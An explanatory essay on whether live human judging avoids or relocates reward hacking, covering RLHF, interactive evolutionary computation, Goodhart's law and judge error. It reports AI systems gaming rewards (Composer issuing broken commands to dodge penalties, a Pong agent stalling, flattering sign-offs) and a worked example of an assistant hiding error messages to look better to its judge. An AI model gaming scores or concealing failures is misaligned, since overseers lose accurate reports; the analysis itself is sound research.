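# Does optimizing directly against live human judges avoid reward hacking or relocate it?

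## How a search works when people do the judging

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard method for training an AI system, such as a chatbot, to do what people want. People compare some of the system's outputs, and developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those comparisons. They then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Using a reward model saves a lot of human labour, but it predicts people's judgements imperfectly, and training hard against it produces outputs that score well for bad reasons.

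*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that came to give high scores to responses containing apologies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta chatbot partly against a model that predicted which messages would draw a heart emoji from users. When the training put too much weight on that prediction, the chatbot began ending its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that the score goes up in ways that don't improve what it is supposed to measure.

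Overoptimization is when a reward keeps rising while the thing it stands for gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how it develops in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human verdicts would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model in place of people and trained other models to imitate it. As they optimized a chatbot against an imitation, the imitation's score kept climbing, while the large model's score rose for a time and then fell.

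If the errors are in the reward model, an obvious remedy is to remove the model and have a live person judge every candidate, so that the search has no such errors to exploit. Researchers have run searches like this since the 1980s, mostly to make pictures, music and designs. The field is called interactive evolutionary computation (IEC), which means evolutionary search in which a person, not a formula, decides which candidates reproduce.

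### Breeding pictures by eye

The first such program came with Richard Dawkins's book *The Blind Watchmaker* in 1986. It showed the user nine symmetrical line drawings, which Dawkins called biomorphs. The user picked one, the computer drew nine random variants of it, and the user picked again. *The Invention of an Algorithmic Biology* (Bullock, 2006) notes that the drawings come to reflect the user's taste over many rounds. Dawkins wanted to demonstrate natural selection to general readers, but artists and engineers saw the program as a tool. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001), a survey of about 250 papers, traces the research of the 1990s back to it.

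*Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (Sims, 1991) describes a richer version, in which each image is a formula that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns a colour. The computer starts by building formulas at random, choosing both the functions (arithmetic, sines and cosines, noise generators, blurs) and their arguments. It then computes the image for each formula and lays the images out in a grid.

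The user then looks at the grid and picks one or two images. The user need not give a reason or a number.

Next the program copies the formulas behind the chosen images, with random changes. A constant may shift a little. One function may replace another, so the absolute value of x becomes the cosine of x. A whole formula may become an argument inside a larger one, which is how complicated images grow out of simple ones. If the user picked two images, the program can also cross them. One method goes through both formulas in parallel and, where they differ, copies the piece from a randomly chosen parent. A looser method inserts a random piece of one formula at a random place in the other. The offspring fill a new grid, and the user chooses again. Each round is a generation, and the set of images on the screen is the population. The number of generations and the size of the population both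 stay small because the user gets tired.

The user doesn't need to know how an image was made, and Sims remarks that users usually give up trying to understand why a formula produces its picture. They select images only by how they look, so any formula that produces a look they like can survive. The program also does some of the selecting. It estimates how long each formula will take to compute and discards the slow ones before the user sees them.

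### The same steps with a reward model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes training simulated robots and programs that play Atari video games. The procedure starts much like a session with the biomorphs. A neural network, called the policy, produces behaviour. The computer shows a person two clips of it, each one or two seconds long, and the person says which is better, typically within three to five seconds.

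At this point the two methods part. In Sims's system the choice itself decides what reproduces. In the 2017 system the choice goes into a database, and a reward model r learns to predict the choices there. The usual rule for doing this, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B as

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)),

and training adjusts r until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. From then on the reward model scores everything the policy does, and a learning algorithm nudges the policy towards behaviour with higher predicted scores. The person judges only a sample.

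The reward model is used because human feedback is expensive. Game-playing systems of that time needed thousands of hours of experience, and Christiano and colleagues considered it "prohibitively expensive" to have a human score all of it. With the reward model, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, which reduced the labelling needed by roughly a factor of a thousand. They estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and, with 5,000 labels, about $36 in human labour at the US minimum wage. A thousand times more labelling would have raised the labour cost to tens of thousands of dollars.

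Language models go through the same steps at a larger scale. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The contractors first wrote model answers, which the system learned to imitate, and then ranked the system's own answers to provide training data for the reward model. In the last stage, which used no human labels, the system wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts and trained on the reward model's scores for them. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, since a reward model is less reliable on outputs unlike those it learned from.

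*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the same stages but notes that production systems rarely go through them just once, because developers keep collecting comparisons from people and updating the reward model. Christiano and colleagues had already found that when they fitted the reward model only to comparisons from the beginning of training, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever trying to score, and played endless, identical rallies. Fresh comparisons guard against such failures, but the reward model still scores each candidate.

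Takagi contrasted these methods well before RLHF existed in its present form. In what Takagi calls the analytical approach, engineers model how a person evaluates things and use that model in the optimizer in place of the person. IEC follows the "synthetic" approach, which "directly embeds a human as a black box evaluator". Takagi defends the synthetic approach by arguing that a perfect model of someone's personal preferences is very hard to build, which is close to the current complaint about reward models.

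The argument has a limit, however, because Takagi places the target of the search in the user's own mind. The user's rating expresses how far the output on the screen is from that target. Takagi grants that both the target and the ratings fluctuate over time, and cites simulations in which evolutionary search coped with this. But beyond these fluctuations, the user can hardly be wrong, because there is no standard outside the user's mind to check the ratings against.

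IEC researchers also worked on predicting users' judgments. Sims had already suggested saving users' choices and building a system that would learn from them what makes an image succeed, which would effectively be a reward model. By 2000, Takagi had counted 16 papers on predicting users' ratings to reduce the users' work. Researchers in evolutionary computation call such a model a surrogate.

### Where the errors can enter

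Three quantities help to keep the possibilities apart. The target value, V, is what the search is supposed to improve: the correctness of an answer, say, or a user's enjoyment. The judgement, J, is the verdict that a live person gives on a candidate. The recorded reward, R, is the number that the optimizer actually receives. The gap between what the optimizer pursues and what anyone wanted then splits in two:

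R − V = (R − J) + (J − V).

The last term, J − V, is judge error, the amount by which the person likes the candidate more or less than it deserves. The other term, R − J, is model error if a reward model supplies R. If a rule computes R from people's clicks, edits or replies, R − J is recording error, the difference between that score and what people thought.

Gao and colleagues make nearly the same distinction when they discuss the limits of their experiments. They measured the mismatch between a reward model and the labels it imitates. They also identify a second source of overoptimization that their set-up could not capture, the mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend. Their example is a robotic hand that trained on human feedback and learned only to *appear* to grasp a ball. A more faithful reward model would not have helped, since the human judgments it had to predict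 were already wrong.

In Sims's system the click is the judgement, so R equals J except for occasional misclicks. Live selection therefore removes the term R − J, but it leaves J − V untouched, and the optimizer now works directly on the person's verdicts. *Three Research Directions of Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2018) proposes that, because the search optimizes its outputs on a person's own scale of evaluation, researchers can study the outputs to learn about the scale. If that is right, a quirk in the scale should show up in the outputs too.

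### When the reaction is the target and when it is evidence

How much judge error matters depends on what the search is for. Suppose someone breeds an image to hang on their own wall. V is that person's liking for the picture, and J is a direct report of it. The two can still differ a little, since a picture that pleases today may grate in a month, but a picture is unlikely to score well without being good.

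When a reader judges whether an answer is correct, V is a fact about the answer, and the reader's approval is only evidence of it. An answer can win approval by being confident, fluent or long, none of which makes it true. J − V can therefore be large, and a search might find ways to make it larger.

Researchers have used IEC on both sides of this line. Sims describes users who follow whatever looks interesting, with no goal, so it is hard to say what would count as a mistake for them. Takagi reports work in geophysics in which a genetic algorithm proposes past conditions inside the Earth, a simulation runs forward from them, and an expert judges whether the result is plausible. The expert may be satisfied with the result even if the proposed conditions never existed.

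Most IEC work lies nearer the first end. Takagi's count of papers by field, which covers work up to the year 2000, has 208 entries for applications. Of these, 97 are in art and animation, lighting, music, editorial design and industrial design. Another 20 are in database retrieval, where users look for images or music that suit an impression they have in mind. Together these fields make up a little over half of the entries. If decades of evolved pictures had produced no complaints of reward hacking, that would be weak evidence that live judges resist it, because in most of that work the judge's reaction was itself the goal.

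### What "removing the reward model" can mean

Doing without a reward model can mean live human selection, as in Sims's system, but it can also mean training on stored preferences. The best-known method of the second kind is *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO. In RLHF with a drift penalty, the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The reward can therefore be inferred from how much more likely the trained model makes an answer than the starting model did. DPO uses this relationship to fit the chatbot directly to the recorded comparisons, so the chatbot also serves as the reward model.

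DPO removes the separate reward model, but no person judges the new outputs, and overoptimization persists. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained language models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. As they let the models move further from their starting point, quality rose and then fell, much as in ordinary RLHF. Runs with a loose constraint on this movement often peaked after only a quarter of the data. GPT-4, rather than people, judged quality, so the exact curves deserve some caution. Still, the results make it hard to treat DPO as a test of what live judges would do.

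A product can also compute rewards from what its users do, as Cursor does to train its coding assistant, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe putting a version of the assistant in front of users, turning their responses into reward signals and releasing an improved version as often as every five hours. They value the method because it uses real users and so avoids the errors of simulated ones, but it introduces errors in how their responses are recorded. At one stage the system discarded any example in which the assistant had issued an invalid command, and the assistant learned to avoid bad scores by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It did not need to fool any users, because it exploited the rule for discarding examples.

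Training on feedback from live users can still involve a reward model. The heart emojis in the Meta experiment came from users in real conversations, but only about 0.1% of messages received one. Han and colleagues therefore trained a model on a million examples to predict the hearts, then trained the chatbot to raise that model's score.

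## What theory predicts when the reward model is removed

Removing the reward model eliminates model error (R − J) and leaves judge error (J − V), but this doesn't determine how much of either error the winning candidate's score contains. An error that adds the same amount to every candidate's score doesn't change which one wins, but an error that is large for only a few candidates can.

### Picking the best of sixteen

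Suppose a system produces 16 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Across candidates, V is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The judges share a bias with variance 0.25, so they all overrate certain candidates, perhaps because of a confident tone. Each judge also adds private noise with variance 1, from mood, inattention or personal taste. Averaging the verdicts of a panel of 100 judges cuts the noise variance to 0.01. A reward model that imitates the panel adds its own error with variance 0.5. All these quantities are independent.

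The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The winning score is therefore about 1.77 times the standard deviation of all the scores, and each ingredient of the score contributes to it in proportion to its variance:

expected amount of an ingredient in the winner = 1.77 × (variance of the ingredient) / (standard deviation of the scores).

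With the reward model, the total variance is 1 + 0.25 + 0.01 + 0.5 = 1.76, and the standard deviation is 1.33. The winner's expected V is therefore 1.77 / 1.33, or about 1.33, and its expected shared bias is a quarter of that. Without the reward model, the total variance falls to 1.26 and the standard deviation to 1.12, which raises the expected V to 1.57. With a single live judge, the total variance is 2.25.

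| Who or what supplies the score | V in the winner | Shared bias in the winner | Noise and model error in the winner | Winning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 live judges | 1.57 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| Reward model imitating the 100 judges | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 2.34 |
| One live judge | 1.18 | 0.29 | 1.18 | 2.65 |

Removing the model helps by raising V from 1.33 to 1.57, but it also raises the shared bias in the winner from 0.33 to 0.39. Selection that was wasted on the model's errors now acts on people's verdicts, which contain quality and bias in a ratio of four to one. In this sense, direct judging reduces reward hacking but also relocates some of it.

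The single live judge does worse than the reward model because that judge's private noise is larger than the model's error. The number of judges therefore matters a great deal once the model is removed. The winning scores are also a poor guide to the quality of the winners, since the single judge gives the highest winning score to the worst of the three picks.

### What averaging can't remove

Private noise shrinks in a panel because one judge's overrating offsets another's underrating. A bias that everyone shares has nothing to offset it. For n judges,

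variance of the panel's average error = shared variance + (private variance / n).

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what this formula implies for a search that exploits a panel's errors. One consequence is that disagreement among the judges does not measure their shared bias, although people often treat it as a warning sign. The expected disagreement is (n − 1)/n times the private variance and does not depend on the shared variance. Judges can therefore all agree on a wrong answer, or disagree widely even though their average is right. In the example, the expected disagreement among the 100 judges is 0.99 whether their shared bias has a variance of 0.25 or 25.

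Under the formula, extra judges also quickly stop helping. In the example, one judge has an error variance of 1.25 and the panel of 100 has 0.26, so the panel is equivalent to about 4.8 judges with fully independent errors. A panel of any size would be equivalent to at most five.

Cleverer analysis of the scores can't reveal the shared bias either. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a substitution. If you add the value of any feature of the candidates to their true quality and subtract the same value from every judge's error, every score stays the same. A panel that overrates confident answers therefore gives the same scores as a panel for whom confidence really is part of a good answer. Telling the two apart requires a measure of quality from outside the panel, and that measure has to be accurate, because random noise in it looks just like an error common to all the judges.

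The experiments used language models as judges, so they illustrate the mathematics but don't measure people. In one test, four model judges reduced error only about as much as 1.5 independent judges would have. In another, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and model judges chose among them. Compared with single judges, panels of five chose correctly 2.8 percentage points more often, and their winning scores overstated quality by 0.107 less on a standardized scale. The small model solved only 3% of the problems, so there were few correct answers to choose. Human judges may share fewer errors than models trained on similar data, or more if they all rely on the same cue.

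### When more selection starts to hurt

In the example with normal errors, expected V never falls as the number of candidates grows, because it equals the expected maximum divided by a fixed standard deviation, and the expected maximum only rises. With 100 live judges and 1,000 candidates, the winner has a V of 2.89 and a bias of 0.72. With a million candidates, the figures are 4.33 and 1.08, so the winner keeps getting better even though its bias grows. The example must leave something out, because Gao and colleagues saw quality rise and then fall with their reward models.

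The result doesn't require exactly normal errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that V rises without limit as the required score rises, provided that V has no upper limit and the error is independent of V and has sufficiently thin tails (extreme errors are very rare).

Letting the bias depend on quality doesn't by itself produce a late decline either. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study the case in which V and the error are jointly normal but correlated. The law in the title comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it as a means of control. Write a for the variance of V, b for the variance of the error and c for their covariance. Among candidates that score above a high threshold m, the expected V is approximately

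m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that V varies more than the error does, so the fraction is always positive and V keeps rising. The fraction is negative only if c is below −a, which requires the error to vary more than V. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, for instance, V drops by a quarter of a point for every point that approval rises. But such judges prefer worse candidates on the whole, so selection lowers V from the start, which can't explain a curve that rises and then falls.

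If errors have heavy tails, the average V of the selected candidates can fall back to what it would be with no selection as the threshold rises. An error has heavy tails if enormous values, though rare, are much more common than under a normal distribution. When errors are normal, a very high score most likely comes from a good candidate with a fairly lucky error. When they have heavy tails, one extreme error can account for the whole score, which is then almost no evidence about V. Kwa and colleagues prove this result for independent errors whose tails are sufficiently heavier than those of V.

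*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives an example in which V is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error follows a power law with a standard deviation 256 times smaller than that of V. Across all candidates, the correlation between score and V exceeds 0.9999. As selection gets stricter, the V of the selected candidates rises towards its maximum, then drops sharply back to the average for all candidates.

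From this they derive a rough limit on how narrowly a selector with such errors should choose. At a correlation of 0.9, choosing anything narrower than the top 49% may be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and choosing the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The panel of 100 judges in the earlier example has a correlation of 0.89 with V and selects the top 6%, which is fine with normal errors but could be well past the peak with power-law errors.

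Outcomes get worse if the error's tails are heaviest for bad candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of V, yet selection drives V down without limit because the worst candidates have the heaviest-tailed errors. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors tend to accompany low values of V, and selection pushes V to its minimum. V falls even faster in that example when the error's tail is somewhat lighter, so tail weight alone doesn't determine the danger.

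It's unclear whether human verdicts have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores from two reward models were mostly consistent with light tails, but that is evidence about models rather than human judges. They also point out that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe they describe. A person who rates from one to five, or clicks on one picture in a grid, can't give a candidate a score a thousand times higher than usual.

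A limit on J does not limit the judge's error, J − V. A bridge design can receive five out of five and the bridge can then collapse, which makes the error enormous because V is so low. El-Mhamdi and Hoang raise this possibility, though they call their discussion speculative. When the measure has no long tail but the goal has a long tail of disasters, the error has a long tail too.

### A trade-off that needs no freak errors

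V can fall even when the judge is consistent, every quantity is bounded and nothing is random. Suppose a writer has one unit of effort to divide between the quality of an answer, q, and its polish, p, so that q + p = 1. Only quality matters, so V = q. The judge responds to both, with diminishing returns:

J = √q + √p.

At any fixed level of polish, this judge always gives more approval to higher quality. But if the writer starts with all the effort on quality, J is 1, and moving a tenth of the effort to polish raises J to 1.26. J reaches its maximum of 1.41 at q = p = 0.5, where V is half of what the writer could have achieved.

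With the same judge, V can rise and then fall. Suppose the writer starts with an unpolished draft at q = 0.5, with the other half of the effort unspent, and always makes the small change that raises J fastest. Quality and polish both improve until the effort runs out, when q is about 0.67. After that, J can rise only by trading quality for polish, and q falls back to 0.5. J rises throughout, but most of its gain comes while V is also rising (from 0.71 to 1.39), and V falls only during the last small gain (from 1.39 to 1.41).

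Kwa and colleagues mention this kind of competition for limited resources as a reason to expect harm from extreme optimization even where their theorems don't predict it. For live judging, it seems to me more worrying than heavy tails, because it requires only that people value something besides the target and that the search reach the point where more of one means less of the other.

The point at which more selection starts to lower true quality depends on which candidates the judge overrates. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, works through a system with five possible outputs. The best output has a true value of 0.9 and appears 16% of the time, and the average value with no selection is 0.31. In one version, the highest-scoring output is nearly worthless and appears only 0.5% of the time. Picking the highest-scoring of eight candidates raises the average true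 value to 0.68. With 100 candidates the average falls to 0.29, and with 1,000 it falls to 0.10, because a set of 1,000 almost always includes the nearly worthless output.

In the other version, the scorer overrates a worthless output that appears half the time. Even choosing between two candidates then lowers the true value from 0.31 to 0.18. The calculation is the same whether the scorer is a machine or a person. Considering only a few candidates gives some protection against a judge's mistakes if they are rare, but none if they are common.

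Wahi also compares selection with two other ways to optimize a system, retraining it and rewriting its instructions, and finds no fixed safety ranking among the three. With the rare defect, a limited adjustment of the output probabilities, which stands in for a rewritten prompt, avoids the collapse and ends at a true value of 0.60. With the common defect, the same adjustment ends at 0.04, because the judge's mistake is close enough to the system's starting point that even a limited method can reach it.

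### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail under optimization. Each can arise from the reward model's errors or from the judges' errors, and removing the reward model eliminates only the failures caused by its own errors.

The best-of-16 example shows regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high score also selects for the noise in that score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone, and describes this form as the easiest to beat, since a statistician can discount a high score in advance. With 100 live judges, a winning score of 1.98 implies a V of about 1.57. The discount corrects expectations, but in the normal example it doesn't change the candidates' order, so the same one wins. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable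 with any inexact measure.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization leads to unusual cases where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. A common cause is a simplified formula that fits ordinary cases but fails on extreme ones. Reward models are prone to this, and live judging removes that version of the problem because a person who sees a strange output can react to its strangeness. But Manheim and Garrabrant also describe instruments that misread wind speeds beyond their design limits, and people have something like design limits too. For example, trusting a confident tone works well when confidence usually accompanies knowledge, but it fails once optimization can produce confidence far more easily than knowledge.

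In causal Goodhart, an intervention breaks the link between measure and goal. In an example from Gao and colleagues, informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to score length, and optimization then produces longer answers that are no more informative. A human judge who treats length as a sign of effort can be misled in the same way. Wahi reports a similar case from a production system with a language model as judge. After a prompt change made the system adopt vocabulary that the judge rewarded, the pass rate for its explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but its precision in identifying defects did not change.

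A system optimized against a live judge can also change the judge. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a user whose taste drifts towards whatever a recommender has already shown. They compared 100,000 settings of the recommender using a score that underestimated the drift. The setting with the best score achieved a satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best available setting. This loss came from a wrong model of the user, so testing the settings on the real user would have avoided it. However, the simulation defines satisfaction as closeness to the user's current taste. If the goal is to serve the user's original taste, the user's live verdicts also drift away from the goal.

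Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows which measure a selector will use and filters the options first, keeping those in which its own goal coincides with the measure's errors. The selector's honest choice then serves the agent. An AI system that decides which candidates a person sees could do this, and replacing the reward model with a person doesn't remove that opportunity. The formulas in Sims's image-breeding system have no goals, so decades of evolved pictures offer little evidence about adversarial Goodhart. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see it in their experiments because they judged the models of 2022 too weak to manipulate a reward on purpose.

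### Judges who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies judge error that arises because the person sees only some of what the AI system did. For example, the person reads a log, forms beliefs about which events could have produced it, and judges by the average value of those events. That average is J, and the value of what really happened is V. The analysis concerns RLHF, but it assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that learns J perfectly. Because this leaves no model error, the conclusion applies equally to an optimizer that works on the live verdicts.

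They measure two kinds of error. Overestimation is the amount by which J exceeds V, or zero if it doesn't. Underestimation is the amount by which V exceeds J, or zero if it doesn't. Both are averages over everything that a policy might do, and their difference is the average judge error:

average J − average V = overestimation − underestimation.

Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if judges overestimate its performance more and it looks better to them. It shows *overjustification* if judges underestimate its performance less and it is truly worse. The paper's example of overjustification is a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain the past week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan, but spends the full hour proving how much work it was. The adviser ends up better informed, but the project suffers from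 the lost planning time.

Their theorem compares the policy that looks best with the one that is truly best, when the two differ. If each state of the world always produces the same observation, the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. It has a higher average J (how good it looks) and a lower average V (how good it is) than the truly best policy, so its overestimation minus its underestimation must be larger. This requires higher overestimation, lower underestimation or both. Higher overestimation in a policy that looks better is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation in a policy that is worse is overjustification.

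The paper's main example has an assistant that installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. Stopping after the driver is worth 1. A successful CUDA installation brings the total to 11, and a failed one brings it to −4. The assistant can also hide a failure by suppressing the error messages, which brings the total to −5 because the person dislikes the concealment. Suppose the installation works half the time. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the person thinks the assistant is equally likely to have stopped early or hidden a failure, and so values the silence at −2, the average of 1 and −5.

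| What the assistant does | True value (V) | Value as judged (J) |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Hiding errors is worse than logging them but looks better to the person judging, because when the log is silent, that person thinks a harmless explanation is as likely as a cover-up. Honest logging would look better only if the person were more than five-sixths sure that a silent log meant a cover-up.

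More suspicion can cause the opposite problem. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, and that a silent log makes the person 90% sure of a cover-up. The assistant should stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1, but the person values stopping at −4.4. Trying CUDA and logging the likely failure is worth −2.5, and the person values it correctly, so the optimizer chooses it. The only benefit of the attempt is a log that shows the assistant hid nothing.

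More careful judging helps only up to a point, because the log doesn't contain the missing information. Lang and colleagues show that the gap would close if the person knew exactly which policy the assistant was following and reasoned perfectly about its consequences, but they consider this unrealistic. They also tried to correct for the gap in four small simulations that ordinary RLHF got wrong, by fitting a reward model that accounted for what the simulated person could see and believe. This led to the best policy in three of them, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. The correction requires knowing what people believe about events they can't see, which is hard to establish outside a simulation. It also requires a model between the verdicts and the optimizer, which direct selection by live judges doesn't have.

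## How fatigue and small populations limit the search

The damage from a judge's errors depends partly on how strongly the search selects, and human fatigue limits how many generations it can run. Takagi puts the usual maximum at 10 or 20. Populations are also small, because pictures have to fit on one screen and users have to remember sounds or films that they play one after another. SBART, a picture-breeding program that Takagi describes, shows 20 images per generation.

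Many runs are shorter still. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation with Evaluation Characteristics of Multi-IEC Users* (Henmi, Iwashita and Takagi, 2006) mentions a system for designing microscopic machines that ran for 10 generations and one for lighting computer graphics that ran for four. In *An Adaptive Method for Target Curve Selection* (Ravizza, Villegas and colleagues, 2025), 24 students in Japan compared headphone tunings over eight generations, with a population of only five. Sessions averaged about half an hour.

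### How much information the choices carry

Suppose a user picks one image out of 20 in each of 20 generations. A choice among 20 equally likely options carries log2(20), or about 4.3 bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes/no question. The whole session therefore carries at most

20 × log2(20) ≈ 86 bits,

which is about as much as a 26-digit number. The real figure is lower, since some choices are predictable and others are close to random. If the user rated every image from one to five, the session could carry up to 930 bits, but it would take far more work.

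By comparison, the 5,500 human labels used for an Atari run in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues could carry up to 5,500 bits, and the reward model trained on them could keep scoring behavior without further human input. A search that relies on a live judge gets no more guidance once that person stops judging.

Eighty-six bits would still be a lot of selection if the search used them all, because picking the best of 1,000 candidates takes only 10. In practice a search uses far fewer. In *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, Quiroz, Louis and colleagues ran tests on OneMax, a standard exercise in which the candidates are strings of ones and zeros and the best string is all ones. Each string had 100 digits. A program standing in for the user picked the string with the most ones from a set of nine, 20 times in all.

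Those picks could carry up to 63 bits of information. Random strings have 50 ones on average, and the best strings at the end of the runs had about 70. Roughly one random string in 25,000 has that many, so the 20 picks achieved about as much as searching through 25,000 random strings, which is about 15 bits of selection.

A lack of reward hacking in such runs is therefore weak evidence about stronger optimization. In 20 generations of 20 images, the user sees at most 400 candidates. If one candidate in 10,000 has a flaw that the user would mistake for a virtue, a random sample of 400 has only a 4% chance of including one. Breeding can reach rarer candidates than random sampling can, but only if the user also likes the intermediate images. A short search may also stop before it does any harm. The writer in the earlier example sacrificed quality for polish only after having no more effort to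 put into both.

Wahi's calculations showed that a short search does not protect against common mistakes. We can therefore learn something about common shortcuts from short runs, if someone measures the target value separately.

### What tired users do

The simplest effect of fatigue is that the user stops. McCormack (2020) describes a typical session as ending when the user finds a satisfactory form or "runs out of patience". Stopping early lowers quality, but it also gives some protection against overoptimization, just as developers can stop training before further optimization against a reward model makes the results worse. This protection is unreliable because people's patience is unrelated to where true quality peaks.

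Users who carry on may choose less carefully. *User Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation* argues that a tired user "probably misleads the algorithm". If the mistakes are random, "misleads" is a bit strong, because random noise weakens selection for every trait, including those favored by the judge's quirks. In the earlier best-of-16 example, a single noisy judge picked lower-quality winners than a panel did, but those winners also reflected less of the bias that all judges share.

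Quiroz and colleagues measured the loss by adding random noise to their simulated user's counts of ones. The table gives the average number of ones in the best string after 20 picks, with one pick every five generations. One version of the program showed the nine strings most like the last pick, and the other showed nine varied strings.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Nine strings most like the last pick | Nine varied strings |
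|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.3 | 77.1 |
| 1 | 70.9 | 76.2 |
| 2 | 67.0 | 72.3 |
| 5 | 60.4 | 65.2 |

A varied display makes a bad pick easier to correct, because otherwise the next screen fills with candidates similar to that pick. The results with heavy noise are less encouraging than the simulations Takagi cites.

Inconsistent choices have causes besides fatigue. McCormack attributes them to users' weak grasp of the space of possible designs. Users also learn as they go. *Interactive Genetic Algorithms for Adaptive Decision Making in Groundwater Monitoring Design* describes a system that tracked this learning in both novices and experts. A user whose later choices contradict earlier ones may be tired or may have learned more about the problem.

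The rating scale also drifts. Users rate each candidate against the others on the screen, so a picture that earns a four in the first generation might earn a two in the tenth, when the competition is stronger. Pei and Takagi (2018), in *Research progress survey on interactive evolutionary computation*, point out that this helps the program choose between candidates, because on an absolute scale nearly all of them would score badly at first and well later. But relative ratings don't show progress, since a run can produce a five in every generation without improving. To find out whether the candidates have improved, someone has to compare early and late ones side by side.

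Finally, tired users might rely more on cues that are quick to see, such as symmetry, brightness or bold colour. This would be the most serious effect for reward hacking, because it would repeatedly push choices in the same direction, and the search would produce candidates with more and more of the cue. This remains a conjecture, since there seems to be no published experiment that tests it by showing users the same candidates early and late in a session.

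Such an experiment could show whether tired users just rate more noisily or use symmetry as a shortcut. If fatigue only adds noise, late ratings should correlate less with both quality and symmetry than early ones do. If users fall back on symmetry, the correlation with quality should drop while the correlation with symmetry holds steady or rises.

The existing studies address different questions. Makin, Bertamini and colleagues (2016), in *A Gaze-Driven Evolutionary Algorithm to Study Aesthetic Evaluation of Visual Symmetry*, asked whether people's liking for symmetry fades with familiarity, not tiredness. Henmi and colleagues had groups of 10 or 11 people rate the same 15 designs, but compared their ratings with one another's, not with their own earlier ones. On a five-point scale, two people typically differed by 1.1 points on the microscopic machines, 1.5 on the lighting and 1.9 on how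 much they liked the logos. Two people rating at random, using all five points equally often, would differ by about 2. In water planning, Piemonti, Babbar-Sebens and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive genetic algorithm for user-centered design of distributed conservation practices*, report a "critical lack of data" on how different people interact with these systems.

### What small populations do by chance

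Even if the user never tires, a small population can lose features by chance. Suppose one image out of 20 has an unusual feature that doesn't affect the user's choices. If the program creates the next generation by copying 20 parents at random, the chance that the feature vanishes immediately is (19/20)^20, or 36%. In a population of 1,000 where 50 images have the feature, the chance is practically zero. Biologists call such random changes genetic drift.

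The loss is much faster in a system like Sims's, where the user picks only one or two parents. Features found only in the other images disappear, including ones the user might have wanted later, unless a mutation happens to restore them.

As variants disappear, the candidates grow more alike. With random parents and no mutation, the chance that two members of a population of N differ in some feature shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − 1/N in each generation. Over 20 generations, a population of 20 loses 64% of its variety, while a population of 1,000 loses 2%. Selection usually speeds up the loss. The search can therefore settle on similar candidates before it has found a good one, which researchers call premature convergence.

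The survivors also pass on traits that nobody selected, an effect geneticists call hitchhiking. A user who picks an image for its texture gets its green tint as well. If that image is the only parent, nearly every image in the next generation is green, and the user can no longer choose against green because the screen shows little else.

The screen may be full of look-alikes by the end of a session, but a search with random choices would produce them too, so they don't show that the search has found the user's ideal.

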